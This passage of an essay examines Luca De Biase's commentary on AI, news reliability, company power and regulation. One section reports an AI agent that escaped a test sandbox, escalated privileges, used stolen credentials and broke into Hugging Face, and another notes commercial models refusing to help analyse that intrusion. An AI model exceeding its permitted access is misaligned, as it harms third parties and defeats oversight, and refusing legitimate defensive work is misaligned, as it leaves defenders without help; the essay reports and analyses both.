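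Poor attribution also costs publishers money. DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the study, warned in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that without that money media organisations lose the ability to produce high-quality journalism. The broadcasters have an interest in the results because they compete with AI assistants for the public's attention, and their own employees graded the answers. They did not grade newspaper articles in the same way, so the study can't show that a reader would have done better with a newspaper.

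The second test came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation. Its auditors found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, according to Prima Pagina News' *L'allarme di NewsGuard* (2025). The rates ranged from 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude to 56.67 per cent for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40 per cent. These percentages are consistent with about 30 questions per chatbot, in which case one answer would change a score by more than three points. Small differences between chatbots therefore mean little, but the overall rise is harder to dismiss.

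Gemini had the second-lowest rate in NewsGuard's test, at 16.67 per cent, but did worst in the broadcasters' study. The results are compatible, because a chatbot can reject a well-known falsehood and still cite its sources badly. Combining the two tests into a single ranking of trustworthiness would be misleading.

NewsGuard's explanation for the rise complicates De Biase's 2023 account, in which errors came from a machine built to write plausible text. Chatbots used to decline more questions or mention the limits of their data, according to its analyst McKenzie Sadeghi. Now they search the web and sometimes pick up material that Russian and other disinformation networks have put there. A chatbot may summarise such a page accurately and still give a false answer. Searching can prevent some fabrications, but it makes the answer depend on the quality of what is online. De Biase's ecological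 language fits this problem, since the error begins in the information environment and reaches even readers who never visit the original page.

The tests support De Biase's insistence on documentation and verification. AI assistants in 2025 were much less reliable than technophiles expect the technology to be, but one year's results can't refute a forecast that machines may replace journalism sooner or later. The tests also don't show that journalism can regain its relevance, because errors will send people back to newspapers only if people notice them. The results are more than a year old, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. The EBU (2025) called for continuing independent monitoring for this reason, and it is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism.

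### What professionals need to learn

In the essay, De Biase writes that managers, doctors, educators, financiers and entrepreneurs need a way to find good information and distinguish it from disinformation. He says they will have to learn to assess news as it reaches them, and that in doing so they will contribute to journalism themselves. He does not forecast how many jobs AI will eliminate.

This is the most practical part of his argument because it relies on self-interest. A manager who believes a false report about a supplier may lose money, and a doctor who believes one about a drug may harm a patient, so they have more reason to check than someone scrolling through a social network. But they often have little time, which De Biase himself treats as the scarce resource. He suggests that online spaces for collaborative journalism could help, but he does not explain who would build or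 pay for them.

Expertise helps people catch errors only in their own field. Finocchiaro, De Biase and Pollicino had observed in 2023 that people who knew a subject were more likely to be disappointed by ChatGPT's errors. A cardiologist may spot a mistake about heart medication at once but miss an equally serious one about a pension fund. Professionals therefore need habits that work outside their specialty, such as looking for the original document and asking who benefits from a claim.

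De Biase expects support from universities, museums, libraries, archives, companies and public administrations, which all have an interest in the public recognising good knowledge. He warns that they will have few resources and little impact if they defend their relevance only with propaganda. He would prefer them to treat knowledge as a commons, as he described facts in 2016, and to produce it by a sound method because it benefits everyone.

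## 2026: human-like AI, company power and the "artificial civilisation"

In July 2026 De Biase accused AI companies of something close to the propaganda he had warned universities and public administrations against the year before. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Two days later, on Crossroads, De Biase called this a "so-called incident" and yet another episode in the "anthropomorphisation of AI". He wrote that the account was not very transparent and useful mainly to Big Tech.

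De Biase did not deny the break-in. His post uses the conditional (*sarebbe uscito*, "is said to have left"), as Italian journalists do for claims they can't vouch for. But his column of the day before, whose opening lines appear in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Luca De Biase, le ultime notizie*, states as fact that an OpenAI agent got through Hugging Face's defences. In the column, he objects to the word "incident" because OpenAI had designed the agent to get past defences of that kind. He disputes how OpenAI explained the event. He could be right about the language but wrong about the secrecy or about who gains.

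### Human-like language

Anthropomorphism means describing a machine as if it had human intentions or a will. De Biase regards it as a technique for attracting attention to AI and fascinating the public, according to Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?*. Journalists use it too. His own newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, began its report *OpenAI* by comparing the break-in to a film about a digital apocalypse, with an AI that decides for itself how to proceed and escapes from a room.

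Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, argues in posts quoted by Startmag that words like "escaped" and "gone rogue" do harm because they shift responsibility from people's choices to the machine. He says OpenAI weakened its models' safety filters, gave the models a hacking task and then expressed surprise at the result. He compares this to loosening the lid of a food processor, setting it to maximum and issuing a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. De Biase, who is more cautious, asks whether the agent got out because it was very powerful or because the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, was too weak.

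The complaint about language is a good one when the wording leaves out the people responsible. "The model escaped" mentions nobody a reader could question, while "OpenAI tested a hacking agent in an enclosure that did not hold" describes the same event and points to the people who built the enclosure. But not every human-like verb misleads. When people say that a chess program attacks a bishop, nobody concludes that the program feels hostile. Such verbs mislead when they imply a motive, such as a wish for freedom, that nobody has evidence for.

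### How much the companies disclose

Hugging Face had announced the previous week that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI's role became public only on 21 July, and the company said it was still investigating. De Biase's column, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Il caso OpenAI* (2026), appeared the next day under a headline calling for transparency. He first criticised OpenAI's reconstruction of the event. Some of the opacity he complained of may have been due to the investigation being unfinished.

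Other Italian commentators disagreed about how much OpenAI had explained. Il Foglio's *The Hugging Face hack and the digital Prometheus* (2026) argued that the causes had been identified and shared, and that the case was good news for innovation. L'Indipendente's *L’intelligenza artificiale di OpenAI è “evasa” per hackerare un’altra azienda* (2026) thought it naive to call the episode an escape without considering what OpenAI had intended. It also reported that the agent carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. To answer his own question about the sandbox, De Biase would need to know who chose the test's settings and who was supervising it, which a company can leave out even when it publishes the technical route of an attack.

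Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI did not control the whole disclosure. But only OpenAI could explain how it had set up the test, and an outsider would struggle to tell a full explanation from a selective one.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the Italian research institute AI4I called for independent, rigorous and reproducible assessments as a regular part of developing the most advanced models, with support from national research institutions. AI4I would presumably benefit from such a policy, but it would address De Biase's complaint better than longer statements from companies would.

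### Publicity and real capability

De Biase's claim that the story benefits Big Tech is plausible. Startmag argues that OpenAI can play down its responsibility by calling the event unpredictable, while displaying hacking abilities that it sells through programmes such as Daybreak. But a company can profit from a true story, so any benefit to OpenAI is weak evidence of whether its models are as capable as the story implied.

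The attack itself is better evidence. According to Startmag, the agent found an unknown vulnerability, gave itself greater privileges, moved through several systems, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. L'Indipendente adds that it reportedly used stolen login credentials and at least one unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's production database. Even Floridi accepts that the engineering matters much more than what he calls the "ghost story".

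The agent also got through the defences of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, so a weak sandbox can't be the whole explanation. Floridi says OpenAI made the agent's work easier by reducing its safety filters, but that only lets a model use skills it already has. The agent's skill had limits, though, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

A company inventing a story to sell security products would probably have left out Hugging Face's response to the break-in. According to Startmag, when Hugging Face's technicians asked leading commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, the models refused because their safety rules forbade it. The attacking agent had worked under no such restriction. The technicians had to use an open-weight model instead, one that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

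### Danger without human intentions

The break-in needed no human-like motive. Il Foglio's *Has the machine run away, or did we open the door* (2026) said the agent was trying to pass the test, not to take over the world. Il Foglio's earlier article described it as seeking information it needed to complete its task. An agent of this kind receives a goal, tries an action, examines the result and chooses another. If the information lies outside the enclosure and a flaw leads there, a thorough enough search may find the flaw.

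Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* locates the danger in this persistence, since the agent pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Floridi's food processor is a poor comparison because its blade doesn't look for a gap in the lid, while the agent found a route that its designers had not planned for. A more capable agent will find more such routes.

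De Biase is therefore right that talk of rebellion adds nothing, but dropping such talk does not make the system safer. A program without a will can still do serious damage if it is good at reaching goals and its operators have specified the limits badly. He does not seem to dispute this. In September he wrote that AI companies risked developing "very dangerous technologies", so his objection in July was to the way the companies talk about the danger. Someone who read only the July post could easily conclude that the danger was mostly marketing.

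### Handing judgement to machines

On 12 August, De Biase (2026) reviewed Michele Kettmajer's "La coscienza delegata" in *Kettmajer. La delega tecnologica assoluta e il futuro dell’intelligenza*, whose title refers to "absolute technological delegation". *Coscienza* means both "conscience" and "consciousness", so the book's title could refer to delegating either. Kettmajer also has a blog on Nòva100, under the spelling Kettmaier. De Biase describes him as an entrepreneur and technologist who began comparing technological culture with Christian thought well before "Magnifica Humanitas", Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI. De Biase admires Kettmajer's ability to imagine other people's points of view without getting lost in abstraction. The idea of delegated conscience is Kettmajer's, and De Biase's praise for him does not mean that he agrees with everything in the book.

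Delegation concerns what people let machines do, whatever they call them. A bank that uses a program to sort loan applications by order of arrival has delegated a task. If the program also approves or rejects applications, and the staff no longer feel able to overrule it, the bank has handed over judgement as well, even though the staff may know that the program has no will of its own. Describing the program more accurately would not help a rejected applicant, who needs someone with the authority and time to reconsider the decision.

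The July break-in also involved delegation, since OpenAI set the goal of the test and let the agent choose the means. Agents are useful because a person doesn't have to approve every step. When agents choose their own means, a developer's responsibility includes deciding which ones to rule out. Pope Leo made a related point in a speech to AI scientists, which Catholic World News reported in "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development" (October 2026). He warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

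### "Fondazione" and the artificial civilisation

De Biase brought his arguments about language and company power together in "Fondazione. I principi della civiltà artificiale" ("Foundation: The Principles of Artificial Civilisation"), which Apogeo published in 2026. He announced the book on his personal blog on 15 September. In *È pronto*, De Biase (2026) writes that the book tells the story of a civilisation that does not exist yet but "already dominates the world".

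The "artificial civilisation" is a civilisation, in De Biase's account, because it is organised around a technology of knowledge that may eventually affect everyone and every part of life. It does not exist yet because it is still forming inside an older civilisation, which follows the logic of financial capitalism. It nevertheless dominates because the "technocapitalists" who want to build it keep imposing their story on Western debate, and people already make many choices as if the story were true.

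In a post from the same month, *L’intelligenza artificiale come progetto di civiltà*, Kettmaier (2026) defines civilisation more broadly, as what a society makes of itself with the means it has, including cities, law, language, the measurement of time and ways of remembering. On this definition, AI enters a civilisation that already has many other parts. De Biase's definition gives one technology a central place from the start, which makes the power of its owners easier to see but may exaggerate how much of life that technology will organise. Courts and families, for example, have adopted many technologies of knowledge without being organised around any of them.

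Italy's electricity grid shows how an imagined future can shape present decisions. Terna, which runs the national grid, has received connection requests from data centres for 108 gigawatts of power, while projects ready to start amount to about 2 gigawatts, according to the journalist Federica Meta's *Data center per l'AI, la rete elettrica detta i tempi dei cantieri* (2026). Grid planners have to deal with all the requests now, including those that will come to nothing.

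Some of the building is real. In *Data center, il gigantismo mette a rischio il sistema* (2026), a July column for Il Sole 24 Ore, De Biase cited an International Energy Agency study of satellite images which found that the area of the planet occupied by AI computing centres had tripled in 18 months. In February he had asked similar questions about Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The headline called the Musk economy one story of science fiction and two doses of business.

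In October, Kettmajer (2026) praised "Fondazione" in *Perché ci sono libri importanti da leggere?* for showing how a story about the future can make human choices seem inevitable. Kettmajer states the book's thesis clearly, but the review is not independent, since De Biase had praised Kettmajer's own book two months earlier.

### Too big to fail?

De Biase writes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have raced to control the new world of AI, taken on debt and probably lost sight of whether their accounts are sound. He suggests their projects are so large that they might deserve a new edition of "Too Big to Fail", the title of a history of the banks before the 2007–2008 crisis. He adds that many people think a financial collapse on that scale is possible, but he does not predict one himself.

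OpenAI's figures give his warning some support. Fortune reported in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026). That means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Revenue had almost tripled in a year, so the loss might be a sensible investment if growth resumes. Otherwise, OpenAI will need much lower costs or steady new funding.

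A large loss doesn't make a company too big to fail. Governments rescued banks because they had borrowed heavily, owed money to one another, and held the deposits and processed the payments that everyone else depended on. An AI company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, and its customers don't keep their savings with it.

The comparison works better for the wider system that supplies AI companies with computing power. Meta reports that the bank Lombard Odier expects nine cloud computing groups to make $1,562 billion of capital investments in 2027. That is about 31 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Part of that money will go to things other than new data centres, and large cloud groups have other businesses that can absorb losses. But if demand for AI fell well short of their plans, the damage would reach builders, energy suppliers and lenders who had never bought a share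 in an AI company. How far it would spread depends on how much of the invested money is borrowed, and De Biase's post gives no figures for that.

### Who sets the limits

De Biase writes that the companies asked the American government to stay out, and so risked developing dangerous technologies without limits set by democratic legislation. This is too simple as a description of all three companies, because Anthropic publicly endorsed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, more than eight months before his post. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

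New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. OpenAI currently takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine is unlikely to deter it, though the publicity might.

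These laws address De Biase's complaint about opacity more fully than his complaint about power. A company that must report an incident within three days has less freedom to choose when to disclose it, although the deadline applies only to incidents the law counts as critical. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). None of these laws gives voters or their representatives a say in whether a company should build a more powerful model.

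For now the companies make that decision themselves. In September De Biase wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk were reaching an agreement to slow the development of the most advanced models. On 30 November Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even a much longer pause would have the weakness De Biase identifies, because the company could end it whenever it chose.

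He does not assume that more rules are always better. His July column on European technological sovereignty opened with the European rules on sugar in cafés, which about twenty years ago required individual sachets instead of bowls for hygiene and now ban plastic sachets. A law on advanced AI could become outdated much faster than a law on sugar, which is a reason to favour duties such as reporting and auditing over detailed technical requirements.

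### Possibilism

De Biase writes that the companies' history is essential for understanding how the artificial civilisation began, but not necessarily for understanding how it will develop in the long term. He thinks the future will probably differ from what the powerful imagine. AI might help people deal with climate change, social polarisation, security and ageing populations, and reform education and health. He calls the search for such alternatives "not optimism but possibilism".

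A possibilist, in his sense, doesn't necessarily expect things to go well, as an optimist does, but says only that other outcomes remain open and that people should look for them. Hardly anyone believes that only one future is possible, so this position is easy to defend but hard to test. It is more useful as a response to a particular claim that something is inevitable. If a company says that a hospital must adopt its system or fall behind, a possibilist would ask what else the hospital could do with the same money and which patients would benefit.

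Two of his summer columns make the idea more practical. In June he wrote that even the most marvellous technologies do not change a company until it uses them to alter a process or create something new. If so, people who decide how to use AI have some power over its effects, even if they did not help build it. In July he observed that people looking for a reassuring example to balance fears about AI nearly always cite medicine. A longer list of good examples would make possibilism more persuasive, but his own list in September consists mostly of problems that AI might help with.

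The argument leaves out who would pay. A hospital or a school can choose how to use a model, but few could afford to train one, so their choices still depend on what a handful of companies offer and how much they charge. Open-weight models reduce that dependence, as Hugging Face found when the commercial models refused to help. Smaller European companies could reduce it further, and De Biase has an interest in their success because of his tie to Translated.
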